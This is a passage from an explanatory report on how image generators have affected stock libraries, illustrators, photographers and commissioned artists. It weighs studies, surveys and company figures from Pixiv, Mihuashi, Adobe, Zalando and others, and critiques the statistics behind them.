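| Human-made images sold | −32% | −31% | −32% | −23% | −38% |

Customers bought more pictures overall but fewer human-made ones. This is an example of crowding out, in which competition from machine-made work reduces the amount of human-made work offered or sold. Human contributors lost income because they made fewer sales. Prices were not a factor, because the library charges the same for every image and pays the artist 33 percent of the net price.

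The 22 percent fall in artists may include photographers who kept working. An artist who switched entirely to AI images would disappear from the human-made count, as would one who moved from tennis balls to another subject. If some artists moved to brand subjects, where AI images were not allowed, they would have raised the control group's numbers and made the loss elsewhere look larger.

#### How firm the estimates are

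Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when or how many times. They assumed each image that sold did so once, in its first month. When they instead spread sales over later months, using the pattern in a smaller sample, the increase in total sales shrank from 48 to 13 percent. The fall in sales of human-made images was 34 percent, almost the same as before.

In *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, a revision of the study presented at Northwestern University, Goldberg (2026) estimates that total sales rose by 82 percent and human-made sales fell by 28 percent. The number of active artists rose by 47 percent, instead of the 88 percent reported earlier. The fall in human-made sales is therefore much better established than the size of the overall expansion.

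The revision also changes the findings about the artists who stayed. In the 2025 version, human-made sales fell more than the number of artists making them, so the average remaining artist sold about 12 percent fewer pictures per subject. In the 2026 version, both fell by almost the same percentage, so average sales per artist were nearly unchanged. The artists who stayed may still have lost sales, because both versions suggest that those who left had made less salable pictures, and their departure alone should have raised the average.

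#### Leaving before the competition arrived

Most of the fall in the number of artists uploading human-made pictures came early. The number was already down 16 percent in the six months after the announcement, when few AI images were on sale, so lost sales to AI images can hardly explain that drop. Artists may have expected to lose out, or objected to the policy. Goldberg and Lam found angry posts on contributors' forums, including one that read "how can we compete?", but none in which artists said they were quitting.

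A study of the Chinese creative platform Lofter supports the idea that artists react to a platform's attitude as well as to competition. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* summarizes this work by Hongxian Huang, Runshan Fu and Anindya Ghose on how creators responded to platforms' AI policies. Creators reduced their activity on Lofter more in response to its signals about AI's role than to particular tools or rules, according to the abstract published by Compass Lexecon (2026). The reduction was larger among popular creators and those who also posted elsewhere. Their posts mentioned fear of replacement, low quality and copyright infringement.

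#### Pictures of people

Human-made images held up slightly better in subjects that mostly show people, even though AI images entered those subjects faster. The library requires a signed release for any image with a human likeness. Goldberg and Lam suggest that this rule gives photographers an advantage, since they can get a signature from a model they hire, while a generated face may resemble someone who never agreed.

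The sales figures support this explanation less. Sales of human-made images fell by almost the same percentage in subjects with people as in those without. The share of new human-made images that sold fell by 6.8 percentage points in subjects with people and by 4.0 points in the others. If releases helped, they encouraged photographers to keep uploading but did not protect their sales.

#### Small and large subjects

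Goldberg and Lam split subjects into smaller and larger groups at the median of 374 images. The number of new images and total sales both increased more in the smaller subjects, where there had been little to choose from. Most of their estimates suggest that larger markets are more at risk, although they warn that niche markets are particularly so. Human-made uploads fell by 13 percent in smaller subjects and 25 percent in larger ones, and sales of human-made images fell by 23 percent and 38 percent, respectively.

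The warning could still prove right. The share of new human-made images that sold fell by 7.2 percentage points in smaller subjects and 4.2 in larger ones. Artists in the smaller subjects kept uploading despite the drop, but they may not do so for long.

#### What buyers got

A large supply of cheap pictures can make buyers worse off if it makes good ones harder to find. In Goldberg and Lam's model, the outcome depends on how much cheaper AI images are to make and how much buyers like them. If AI images are cheap but poor, searching becomes tedious, buyers leave and total sales fall. If they are about as good as human-made images, the wider choice attracts buyers, but each picture is less likely to sell. If they are much better, human-made pictures eventually disappear.

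The library fits the middle case, since total sales rose while the share of new images that sold fell. It is less clear how much variety buyers gained. The 2025 version of the study found that AI images made the selection more varied. In the 2026 version, Goldberg reports that AI images cluster heavily around similar characteristics, which may limit their value, and that human artists responded by moving into niches.

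### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style drawings. Viewing is free, and artists use their posts to attract paying subscribers, commissions and book sales, so they compete first for attention. On October 3, 2022, the American company behind NovelAI launched an image generator specialized in this style, with subscriptions from $10 a month.

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used the launch of an image generator to compare illustrators with comic artists. A comic's characters need to look the same from panel to panel, and the generator could not keep them consistent. Given the same prompt twice, it drew a guitarist with different guitar parts and shirt buttons. By November 2022, AI images made up about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 percent of new comics.

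The study covers about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. Fewer than one in 200 switched to posting mainly AI images. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90 percent of the AI images. The newcomers who relied on AI averaged 15 posts a month, ten times as many as established illustrators.

In the six months after the launch, illustrators' uploads fell 10.1 percent relative to comic artists'. The average illustrator had been posting about 1.6 works a month, so the drop amounts to roughly one fewer picture every six months. The most productive 1 percent, who had posted more than 12 works a month, cut their uploads by about 15 percent, while the less productive half increased theirs by 7 percent. Kim and colleagues speculate that some of these artists used AI for sketches or details, but the data cannot show this.

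Earlier studies found declines of 21 to 38 percent, but they covered only popular or highly productive creators, and one examined photographers whose work had been used to train AI. Kim and colleagues argue that such samples exaggerate the effect on the average artist. A buyer or fan might care more about the prolific artists, who supply a disproportionate share of the pictures.

#### Artists who post for money

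Uploads fell by 14.3 percent among commercial illustrators and 9.4 percent among the rest. Illustrators counted as commercial if more than half of their earlier posts linked to a site for selling subscriptions, books or commissions. Only 2.3 percent qualified.

The 14.3 percent figure also depends on the comparison group. It compares commercial illustrators with commercial comic artists, who posted more after the launch than other comic artists did. The same estimates imply that commercial illustrators' uploads fell only about 4 percent relative to those of non-commercial comic artists. The gap between commercial and other illustrators is statistically weak, so the study offers only modest evidence that people who post for money cut back more.

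#### Fewer bookmarks

Pixiv users can bookmark pictures to save them. The site records the date of each bookmark, so Kim and colleagues could measure how much attention a picture received each month. After the launch, bookmarks per human-made illustration fell by 28 to 32 percent relative to comics, about three times the fall in uploads.

Viewers did not necessarily prefer the AI images. In the first months after upload, human-made illustrations averaged 75 bookmarks a month and AI illustrations 63, though the human-made average includes pictures from before the launch. With so many more pictures, viewers had less attention for each one. An illustrator who relied on Pixiv to find subscribers could lose potential customers even if nobody chose an AI image over a commission.

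The comparison of bookmarks is less reliable than the comparison of uploads, because bookmarks for illustrations and comics had already begun to diverge two months before the launch. The economists attribute this early divergence to an unusually large comics fair in August 2022.

#### Competition within a franchise

Most pictures on Pixiv show characters from existing games, comics or series, and AI users favored some franchises over others. They posted a great many images based on the video game *Genshin Impact* but almost none based on the series *Detective Conan*. To measure this difference, Kim and colleagues divided the monthly number of AI illustrations for each franchise after the launch by its monthly number of illustrations before the launch.

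The study's estimates imply that in a franchise with one AI illustration for every two illustrations it used to get, human-made illustrations lost about 45 percent more of their bookmarks than those in a franchise with no AI images. They also imply that its illustrators cut their uploads by about 7 percent more. The pattern for bookmarks is strong, but the one for uploads could be due to chance. AI users also did not choose franchises at random. They may have gone where copyright owners were tolerant or where there were plenty of pictures to train on, and those franchises could have differed in other ways.

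Illustrators adapted slightly. The 15 percent whose descriptive tags, such as "black hair", were most common among AI images had used heavily affected tags about a fifth of the time. They reduced that share by two or three percentage points. The 15 percent most exposed through the franchises they drew began drawing a wider range, but only by 0.06 franchises a month, or about one more franchise for every 17 artists. The study ends in March 2023, so it may have missed larger, slower changes.

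### Commissions on a Chinese art platform

Clients on Mihuashi, a Chinese platform for commissioned art, describe the picture they want and give a price range, and artists then offer to draw it. Few people in China could use foreign image generators until October 6, 2022, when hackers stole NovelAI's model and put it online. Anyone with a suitable computer could then run it for free.

Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, compared orders for full-body anime characters, which the image generator drew well, with orders for wallpaper, which they expected it to draw badly. They report that the average price fell 64 percent, while orders rose 121 percent and revenue rose 56 percent. These figures cannot all be right, because those changes in price and orders would reduce revenue by about 20 percent.

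This is again because the figures are logarithms. Once they are converted, the price fell 47 percent, orders rose 235 percent and revenue rose 76 percent, and these changes are consistent with one another.

Even the smaller price fall does not mean that artists were paid half as much for the same work. Most of the change came from orders for personal use, where the average price fell 63 percent and the number of orders grew about 19-fold. For commercial orders, the price fell only 9 percent and revenue rose 34 percent. Part of the fall could have come from the arrival of many new clients with small budgets. The "price" is also the lowest amount in the client's stated range, and many orders never led to a finished picture. Among completed orders, the average fell 39 percent.

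If lower prices alone had caused the extra orders, the price elasticity of demand would be about 1.9. But the leak could also have increased interest in anime characters at any price, or led people to order small touch-ups of pictures they had generated themselves.

Artists who had registered before the leak won 97 percent of the completed orders afterward. Zhang and colleagues conclude that established artists gained and that newcomers using AI did not replace them. But the data end in February 2023, so newcomers had less than five months to build a reputation. The study does not show how the money was divided among the established artists, or how many of them were using the leaked model.

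More seriously, the study compares only two kinds of picture. If a popular new game had increased demand for character drawings in the autumn of 2022, the result would have been the same. The researchers report very high statistical confidence, but two categories cannot show how much such markets normally vary. The Pixiv and stock library studies, which cover hundreds of thousands of artists and more than a thousand keywords respectively, are much less vulnerable to this.

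### Why artists lost on some platforms and gained on another

The Pixiv and Mihuashi studies concern the same model, the same month and much the same style of art, but the Pixiv study found artists posting fewer free pictures, while the Mihuashi study found them getting more paid orders. Both results could be true of the same person, since an illustrator with more paid work might have less time to post free pictures.

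The platforms also sell in different ways. On Pixiv and in a stock library, the picture exists before anyone looks for it, so a generated picture can replace it directly. A Mihuashi client wants a particular character and usually asks for changes. The artist can use a generator and still get paid for understanding the client, at least while the client finds the generator hard to control.

General freelance websites, where businesses hire designers by the job, would be a useful third case. But the early studies of online work that Goldberg and Lam review found the largest effects in writing and coding, so they provide less evidence about pictures.

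All three studies cover early image generators. The Mihuashi and Pixiv data end in early 2023, and the stock library data about a year later. In March 2025, OpenAI added an image generator to GPT-4o that could redraw a user's own picture in another style, and ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour. Better models also make the original comparisons harder to repeat, because comic artists are no longer a good control group once a generator can keep a character consistent.

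### When buyers make their own pictures

In September 2024, AI images still seemed to be enlarging the stock-image market. Adobe (2024) announced that its stock contributors' earnings were at an all-time high, thanks to strong growth in contributors, submissions and licences. Total earnings can rise while the average contributor earns less, as happened at Shutterstock in the 2010s, but customers were evidently still buying.

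By March 2026, Adobe's stock photo business was shrinking. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Adobe’s Own AI Tool Is Destroying Its Own Stock Photo Business* (2026) quotes David Wadhwani, the executive who runs Adobe's creative products, telling investors that "our traditional stock business saw a steeper decline than we expected". *Story Stocks*, a Briefing.com market news column, reports that the business was worth $450 million and attributes the decline to customers' rapid adoption of Adobe's image generator, Firefly, and another of its AI products.

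Adobe has a reason to prefer this explanation, because it presents lost stock sales as a success for its AI products. In the stock library study, AI images competed with photographs for customers who still intended to pay for a licence. If the explanation is correct, a customer with a generator may not visit the library at all, in which case contributors of AI images lose the sale too. Goldberg and Lam considered this less likely in their setting, because buyers used the library for its reputable sources and clear rights.

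Many German picture buyers also expect to buy less. In January and February 2026, Bauernschmitt surveyed 232 people who obtain pictures for news media, advertisers and other publishers. About 57 percent planned to use AI-generated pictures or video, up from 46 percent a year earlier, and 52 percent were considering making more of their own. In advertising and public relations, 65 percent expected to license less existing material because of AI, and 62 percent expected to commission less. In journalism, about 40 percent expected to cut back.

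These plans were reported by people who chose to answer a trade survey, and they do not show how much less anyone will buy. The combined revenue of the seven German agencies that disclosed figures for both 2024 and 2025 rose by about 4 percent. Seven agencies are too few to represent the German market, and almost none of the agencies in the survey sold AI images.

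## What has happened to visual artists' jobs and pay since 2022?

Sales in a picture library can fall without artists' incomes falling, because artists can find other work. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) found little sign that generative AI had reduced American artists' earnings through 2023. But *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) reports that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in the four years to September 2026. Both findings can be right, because they cover different workers and different years.

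### Artists' pay up to 2024

In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis compared artistic occupations using an index of exposure to language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The index estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that such a model could plausibly perform or help with. Music directors and composers score about 0.70, special effects artists and animators 0.54, art directors about 0.50, craft artists 0.27 and dancers 0.04. If AI was hurting artists, the occupations with high scores should have done worse than the others after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

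Occupations more exposed to generative AI did not do clearly worse than less exposed ones. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey, pay rose slightly faster in the more exposed occupations, but the difference could be due to chance. Employment grew more slowly in some of them in 2023, though only in some versions of the analysis. Makridis prefers the American Community Survey for artists because it includes freelancers. In that survey, earnings in the exposed occupations rose modestly in 2023, and some of that gain faded in 2024. In an interview for the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT*, he called the results "somewhat positive" and acknowledged large margins of error.

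Hours rose more clearly than earnings, so hourly pay may have fallen even if annual income rose. For example, if an illustrator's annual income rose from $40,000 to $41,000 while their hours rose from 1,600 to 1,700, their hourly pay would fall from $25 to about $24. Generative AI may not explain the longer hours, because they began to rise in 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year.

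The data also cover only a short time after the release. The American Community Survey asks about income over the previous twelve months, so many of the 2023 answers partly cover 2022.

A more serious problem for visual artists is that the index measures what language models can do, while illustrators compete with image generators. The index may rank visual occupations in the wrong order. Suppose image generators cut pay by 10 percent in half of all artistic occupations and don't affect the other half. An index that sorted the occupations correctly into two groups would show a 10 percent gap between them. If it sorted them no better than chance, about half the occupations in each group would be affected. Pay would then fall by about 5 percent in both groups, and the comparison would show no effect.

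Makridis also used Gallup surveys to see how artists use AI. About one in four employees in artistic occupations used it frequently, compared with one in five workers overall. Artists were more likely than other workers to use it to generate ideas, and they also used it to automate small tasks. If AI mostly helps with the early stages of a job, it could leave pay unchanged for a while. But these answers come from employees, and freelancers mainly worry that clients will use AI instead of hiring them.

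*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, a 2023 working paper, found that freelancers on a large online platform who worked in highly affected occupations got fewer jobs and earned less after ChatGPT's release. It found similar effects after the release of image generators.

### Jobs in creative industries

Creative industries had previously lost jobs on the scale Politano describes only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and this time there was no general recession. Nearly half of the lost jobs were in film and sound recording, and more than 70,000 were in written publishing. That leaves roughly 30,000 for everything else, including broadcasting, streaming and graphic design.

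Politano's longer period does not explain why the two results differ. Creative industries lost a fairly steady number of jobs each year, about 50,000, so they had probably lost more than 100,000 by the end of 2024, when Makridis's data end.

The difference between an industry and an occupation matters more. A film company employs drivers, carpenters and accountants as well as animators. If it closes, the film industry loses all of those jobs, but a study of artistic occupations should count only the animators and other artists. An animator who then goes freelance still counts as an animator in a household survey, but is missing from most industry job counts, which come from payrolls and leave out the self-employed.

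Makridis's method would also miss losses that affect more and less exposed artists equally. When a studio makes fewer films, it needs fewer actors, who score 0.18 on the index, and fewer art directors, who score about 0.50. If both groups lose work at the same rate, comparing them won't reveal the loss.

Politano is cautious about how many of the losses to attribute to AI. Media companies say little about their use of AI, to avoid a public backlash and protect their copyrights. Hollywood companies have also been merging and moving production abroad, and audiences have been switching to videos by social media creators. Newspapers and magazines had been losing jobs for decades before image generators existed.

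Every part of the digital arts lost jobs while in-person entertainment kept growing, which Politano sees as perhaps the clearest sign of AI's influence. We would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, because AI can't perform live on stage. But the contrast fits the other explanations almost as well. Producers can't move a live concert to a cheaper country either, and short videos on a phone are a closer substitute for a television show than for a night out.

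Comparing jobs within the same film companies would be more informative. AI can already draw storyboards, the sketches that plan a film's shots, but it can't build a set. If companies cut storyboard artists much faster than carpenters on productions of similar size, AI would be a likely cause. If they cut both equally, the main cause is probably that they are making fewer films.

### The latest official figures for photographers

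The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 145,000 photographers' jobs in 2025, about 3 percent fewer than in 2022. The table combines the August 2026 edition of *Photographers* with figures for illustrators, painters and sculptors from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Craft and Fine Artists*:

| | Photographers | Fine artists, including illustrators |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 2025 | 145,000 | 28,900 |
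| Jobs expected in 2035 | 144,000 | 28,000 |
| Expected change | −1% | −3% |
| Median annual pay of employees, May 2025 | $44,660 | $55,490 |

The bureau expects total US employment to grow by 3 percent over the same decade. It names AI as one reason for the decline in both occupations, because it expects generated pictures to replace some stock photographs and compete with illustrators. For photographers, it also mentions smartphones. These projections don't measure how AI has affected either occupation so far.

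A forecast loss of 1,000 photographers' jobs is almost no change, and the bureau's earlier forecasts for photographers missed by much more than that. The bureau expects self-employment to grow as more amateurs and hobbyists enter the occupation, so the whole decline would be among employees. It also expects people to keep wanting new portraits and companies to keep commissioning advertising photographs. Even with fewer jobs, there should be about 10,700 openings a year as photographers retire or leave for other work.

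The number of photographers working as employees may already be falling. In 2025, 67 percent of photographers were self-employed, which leaves about 48,000 employees. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 53,630 in its employer survey of May 2023. The two numbers were calculated differently, so the difference is only weak evidence of a decline.

The median hourly wage of employed photographers rose 9.5 percent, from $19.60 in May 2023 to $21.47 in May 2025, while consumer prices rose about 6 percent. The 2025 figure was still below the median of $24.51 for all US workers. Photographers in publishing and broadcasting earned a median of $30.04 an hour, compared with $18.84 in photographic services, the industry that includes studios.

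None of the pay figures cover self-employed photographers, who are two thirds of the occupation and probably the first to lose work to an image generator, because a company can stop hiring them without having to dismiss anyone. The job count would also miss much of this loss. A photographer whose commissions fall from forty a year to twenty still has one job, as does one who makes up the difference by charging less and working weekends.

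The figures for illustrators are even harder to use, because the bureau counts illustrators together with painters and sculptors. If collectors bought more paintings while publishers commissioned fewer book covers, the combined figure might not change.

### What artists say about their own work

Surveys can ask freelancers directly whether they have lost work, but respondents are rarely typical. The largest recent increase in reported losses comes from the Association of Illustrators, a British professional body. In its 2026 survey, 46 percent of 549 illustrators said they had at some point lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32 percent in 2025. These figures come from 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on the trade magazine *The Bookseller*.

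The Association of Illustrators shared the survey by an open link and asked people to pass it on to other illustrators, agents, teachers and graduates. Its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, explained that the association would use the answers for campaigning and conversations with government. The association also asked to hear from illustrators whom AI had not affected, but those who have lost work to AI have more reason to respond.

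The increase from 32 to 46 percent is more informative than either number, as long as similar people answered both times. Both numbers are shares of illustrators who had ever lost work to AI, so the share should rise over time even if AI takes work at a constant rate. If the same people had answered in both years, about a fifth of those who had not lost work by 2025 would have lost some by 2026.

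A change in who answered the survey probably accounts for some of the rise. Among illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalized group, 60 percent had lost work to AI, compared with 36 percent of the others. These figures imply that about 42 percent of respondents belonged to the first group. If that share was smaller in the 2025 survey, that alone would have lowered the 2025 total. But it can't account for the whole rise, because even the 36 percent among other illustrators is above the 2025 total.

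Illustrators can also be wrong about why they lost a job. The figure would be too low if clients switched to image generators without telling illustrators, and too high if illustrators blamed AI when a client had run out of money. The association warns that a weak economy and years of tight creative budgets have contributed to illustrators' difficulties.

Many illustrators lost modest amounts. Among those who knew they had lost work and could put a value on it, just over half had lost at least £2,500 in the past year, and nearly a quarter at least £10,000. More than half of all respondents said their income from illustration had fallen, whatever the reason.

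AI has also changed the work that remains. About 62 percent of the illustrators had received AI images in a client's instructions or reference pictures, and 36 percent had been asked to copy, alter or redraw one. Some 31 percent had faced pressure to lower their fees, and 27 percent to deliver faster. An illustrator who redraws a generated picture still gets paid, but the client has already decided what the picture should look like, which used to be part of the illustrator's job.

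#### British photographers

Photographers report more lost work than illustrators, but their incomes have not necessarily fallen. The Association of Photographers, another British body, surveyed its roughly 3,000 members, and about 600 replied. According to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), 58 percent had lost commissioned work to AI, and the number of commissioned images members licensed fell by 65 percent. Yet respondents also reported income 10 percent higher than a year earlier.

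Several things could reconcile these answers. Photographers may have lost small commissions and raised their fees for large ones, or a few very successful members may have lifted the average. Members whose businesses failed may also have left the association before the 2026 survey. One respondent's turnover had fallen by more than 60 percent, so the average covers very different experiences.

The share of photographers who had lost work rose in each survey. 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* reports a share of 30 percent in September 2024 and a 21 percent increase by February 2025. The February share was 51 percent if the increase is in percentage points, or about 36 percent if it is relative to the earlier share. The share nearly doubled between September 2024 and the 2026 survey, though some of the rise may come from a change in who answered.

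The association's estimates of lost money are even weaker. In 2026 it reported an average loss of £34,900 per person and a total of about £1 million. Dividing the total by the average gives about 29 people, so only a small share of the roughly 350 respondents who had lost work appear to have given a figure. Photographers with large losses may have been the most likely to work one out.

In 2025 the average loss was £14,400, and 1854 Photography gives a total of £43.2 million for the whole membership. That total is £14,400 multiplied by 3,000 members, as if every member had lost the average amount. If only half had lost work, the total would be £21.6 million.

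#### Two surveys with opposite answers

Two surveys of artists' own use of AI show most clearly how much the choice of respondents matters. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) found that 85 percent of 378 artists never used generative AI in their work. *The state of the creative industry 2026* (May, 2026), a survey by the design magazine Creative Boom, found that 86 percent of 882 creative professionals used AI tools.

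Jiang and colleagues checked that their respondents were professionals, usually by asking for a portfolio, so amateur responses don't explain the difference. But they recruited most of them through the first author's contacts on social media, where many artists strongly oppose AI. Creative Boom surveyed creative professionals more broadly. Neither survey can show what share of all visual artists use AI.

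The two groups were closer in their view of the industry. Only 10 percent of Creative Boom's respondents thought AI's overall effect was positive, although 58 percent called it mixed. In the other survey, 54 percent said AI had reduced their income and 43 percent reported no effect, but 90 percent said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. Many artists therefore seem to have believed that AI had closed off possible work, even though their income had not yet fallen.

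Jiang and colleagues warn that artists with strong or negative opinions were more likely to take part. Some respondents still described benefits. One illustrator and printer had gained customers who wanted handmade work, and others said that publishers forbade AI. Employees were more likely than freelancers to say that their bosses pressured them to use AI.

#### A software company's view

Adobe, which sells both an image generator and the software that many designers use, has published more optimistic evidence. Its *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that US job advertisements for creative professionals rose 8 percent, from about 10,500 in September 2025 to about 11,300 in April 2026.

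The 8 percent increase in job advertisements may not be real. Adobe took the first set of advertisements from the job site Indeed and two portfolio sites, but took the second from a different data company, Revelio Labs, after Indeed changed its rules. The switch could easily have produced the increase without any change in hiring. Advertising also varies with the time of year, and many creative commissions are never advertised as jobs.

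Adobe's survey is more useful for showing which tasks photographers hand over to generative AI. Of the US photography professionals surveyed, 58 percent made substantial use of it to remove distracting backgrounds and 45 percent to retouch color and tone, but only 8 percent did so when setting up cameras and lighting. The survey included just 403 US creative professionals of all kinds, and Adobe does not say how many were photographers.

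Some of its findings also go against Adobe's interest, which makes them easier to believe. Several creative workers told the company that they were getting fewer social media assignments because clients now generated the pictures themselves. Of the US professionals, 46 percent considered AI a threat to their profession, though most were positive about using it.

### First jobs

Beginners use small, simple assignments to learn and to build a portfolio, so this work matters more to them than the fees suggest. PetaPixel's *Photographers Raise Concerns as AI Use Surges Among Clients* (2026) describes photographers' fear that AI will take the dull work they started out on. One worried about the loss of "boring, forgettable 'functional' photography".

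The best evidence on first jobs comes from company payrolls and is not specific to creative work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month through June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11 percent after November 2022, while in the other three it grew about 10 percent. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

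Companies reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them, and base pay hardly changed. This could help explain why Makridis found steady earnings. In a design studio with four experienced illustrators earning $60,000 each and a beginner earning $30,000, average pay is $54,000. If the beginner leaves and isn't replaced, the average rises to $60,000, although nobody has had a raise and the studio has one fewer job. It is unknown whether this happened among artists, but average pay alone could not rule it out.

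Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the 19 percent gap as an early warning, not proof that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. But the gap has kept growing since July 2025, when it was 15 percent, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

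The study is a poor guide to photography for two further reasons. It uses the same language-model index as Makridis, so it may also misjudge visual work. It also covers only full-time employees, mostly at larger firms. A young photographer is more likely to assist a freelancer for a few days a month or to photograph products for a local shop. If that shop started generating its product pictures instead, the lost work would not show up in payroll data.

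Tax records could fill this gap, at least for the self-employed. Researchers could count how many people under 30 report income from photography or illustration for the first time each year, and how many still do so three years later. A drop in the first number would mean fewer people were getting started. If the first number held steady while the second fell, beginners would still be finding their first clients but not enough work to stay.

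## Which patterns from digital photography are likely to recur?

Image generators will probably lead more people to offer pictures, and prices will probably fall first for the most interchangeable ones, as happened when photography went digital. Photographers are also likely to move toward work that requires someone to be present. Average pay may fall while the best-paid photographers keep their incomes, and many more staff jobs may disappear, but these outcomes are less certain.

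Much depends on what the buyer wants the picture for. A newspaper covering a fire needs a record of that fire, but a bank advertising mortgages can use any suitable picture of a house, even if the house doesn't exist.

### A record or a suitable picture?

The distinction is older than image generators. A commenter on photographer Alvin Greis's Fstoppers essay, *How AI Is Repricing a Photographer’s Skills*, traces it to the philosopher Charles Peirce. Peirce called a sign an index if it had a physical connection to the thing it stood for, as smoke has to fire. A photograph is an index because light from the scene made it. A generated picture of the same scene may look identical, but light from the scene played no part in making it.

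Greis argues that buyers of interchangeable photographs were paying for the labor of making them. He considers such a picture worth "exactly nothing" now that the labor is gone. That goes too far, since a bank can still get plenty of use out of a picture of a house, but the bank has no reason to pay a photographer much for one it can make itself.

Even a buyer who needs a record may not need a photographer, because anyone at the scene with a phone can make one. Paid work should be safest where the buyer needs a record and can't easily get a good one in any other way. The table applies this test to typical buyers:

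| Kind of work | What the buyer usually needs | Who else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion campaigns | A suitable picture showing real clothes | The retailer, with an image generator |
| Product pages | A record of the product | The retailer, partly with an image generator |
| Business headshots | A recognizable likeness | The person in the picture, with a phone and an image generator |
| School portraits | A likeness or a record, depending on the parent | Parents, in the same way |
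| Weddings and events | A record | Guests with phones |
| News | A record of an event, or a suitable picture for a general topic | Bystanders, reporters and picture agencies |

### Fashion and product pictures

The online fashion retailer Zalando has released some of the most detailed figures on a large image buyer's switch to AI. About 70 percent of its editorial campaign images in the last quarter of 2024 were AI-generated, according to Reuters' *Zalando uses AI to speed up marketing campaigns, cut costs* (2025). Production took three or four days instead of six to eight weeks and cost 90 percent less. In May 2026, Zalando (2026) put AI's share of the marketing content on its website and app at 90 percent, excluding product pages and advertising elsewhere.

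A 90 percent AI share doesn't mean Zalando canceled 90 percent of its photo shoots, because it also started using many more pictures. FashionUnited's *Zalando fully embraces AI* reports that the company makes 70 percent more content than a year earlier. For every 100 pictures it used then, it now uses 170, of which 17 come from conventional production. The size of the drop in conventional pictures depends on the AI share a year earlier, and Zalando's own accounts of that share conflict. In the May interview, it was "almost zero", which would mean a fall from about 100 conventional pictures to 17. The Reuters figure suggests it was already 70 percent, which would mean a fall from 30 to 17.

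The overall savings are also smaller than the 90 percent figure suggests. Zalando's co-chief executive said the extra content had not increased costs. If total spending stayed the same, the average cost per item fell by 41 percent (1 ÷ 1.7 = 0.59). The 90 percent saving probably applies to individual images, with some of the money going to software, staff and additional pictures.

Many of those additional pictures would never have been a photographer's job. Zalando says it couldn't previously afford to adapt campaigns to each of its 27 markets. It now aims to publish pictures within 24 hours of spotting a trend, which would be hard with a conventional shoot.

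Zalando still needs photographs of the actual clothes. According to Zalando (2026), an image generator working from incomplete information can add a seam, a texture or even a pocket that the garment doesn't have. The company is building a system that automatically compares generated pictures with the original product photographs. But one set of photographs can now support many other pictures, so the need for originals guarantees only one shoot where there might once have been several. Zalando has already made 170,000 AI-generated videos from its existing product photography.

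The clothing chain H&M has done something similar with people. The BBC's *H&M to use digital clones of models in ads and social media* describes its plan for digital "twins" of 30 models. According to Cohen (2025), in *Will AI Replace Creative Photography?*, the company uses pictures of each model taken from many angles to generate images in new settings. H&M released its first such images in July 2025. Semafor's *H&M deploys AI ‘twins’ to model clothes* (2025) notes that the company will need fewer people to produce the same number of fashion shots.

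The models have some protection. PYMNTS's *Digital Doppelgangers* reports that they keep the rights to their twins, are paid when H&M uses the twins and can license them to other brands. H&M said it did not yet know how the project would affect photographers. The Interline, a fashion technology publication, considers photographers and makeup artists at much greater risk than models. A photographer who is paid only for the original session earns nothing from later pictures, while the model can keep licensing their face.

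Photographers who sell all their rights face the same problem even without a digital twin. PetaPixel reports that a client told one photographer there would be no more work because it planned to use AI to make new versions of the pictures it already had. The photographer had not anticipated this when agreeing to a full buyout.

These cases strongly support the expectation that interchangeable pictures will become cheaper first. But photographers may lose orders while their advertised rates stay the same. When microstock arrived, they could at least sell at the new low prices. Zalando, by contrast, lowered its cost per picture by no longer hiring people for much of the work, and contributors to the stock library that admitted AI images lost sales while prices stayed the same.

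### School portraits and business headshots

Some parents have started generating their children's school pictures, even though a portrait would seem to require a record of the particular person it shows. *Parents Are AI-Generating Pictures of Their Kids* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the method, which an influencer demonstrated on TikTok. The parent photographs the child against a plain wall, uploads the pictures to ChatGPT and asks it to keep the child the same but make the result look like a school photo. This replaces a package of prints that usually costs $25 to $60.

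Parents have found that the model sometimes changes their children's eyes, face shape or hairline even after being told to leave the face alone, according to 雷科技 (2026), a Chinese technology publication. The model generates a new picture based on the old one instead of cutting out the child and replacing the background.

Some parents accept this, which suggests that they weren't paying mainly for a record. A school portrait in 1985 may have been the only well-lit picture of a child that year. Parents now have hundreds of pictures on their phones, so the school photographer's contribution is the formal look, which an image generator can imitate.

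Other parents want the photographer's picture but avoid paying for it by using AI to remove the watermark from the preview, much as couples once scanned their wedding prints. In Britain the average spend on a single school photo is £25, and extras can take the bill to £100 or more (Evans, *Say cheap*, 2026). In *AI is normalising the theft of school photos* (Schools Week, 2026), the lawyer Steve Murray writes that one mother who removed a watermark said she couldn't afford the pictures. A parent like her might not have bought the picture anyway, in which case the photographer lost nothing.

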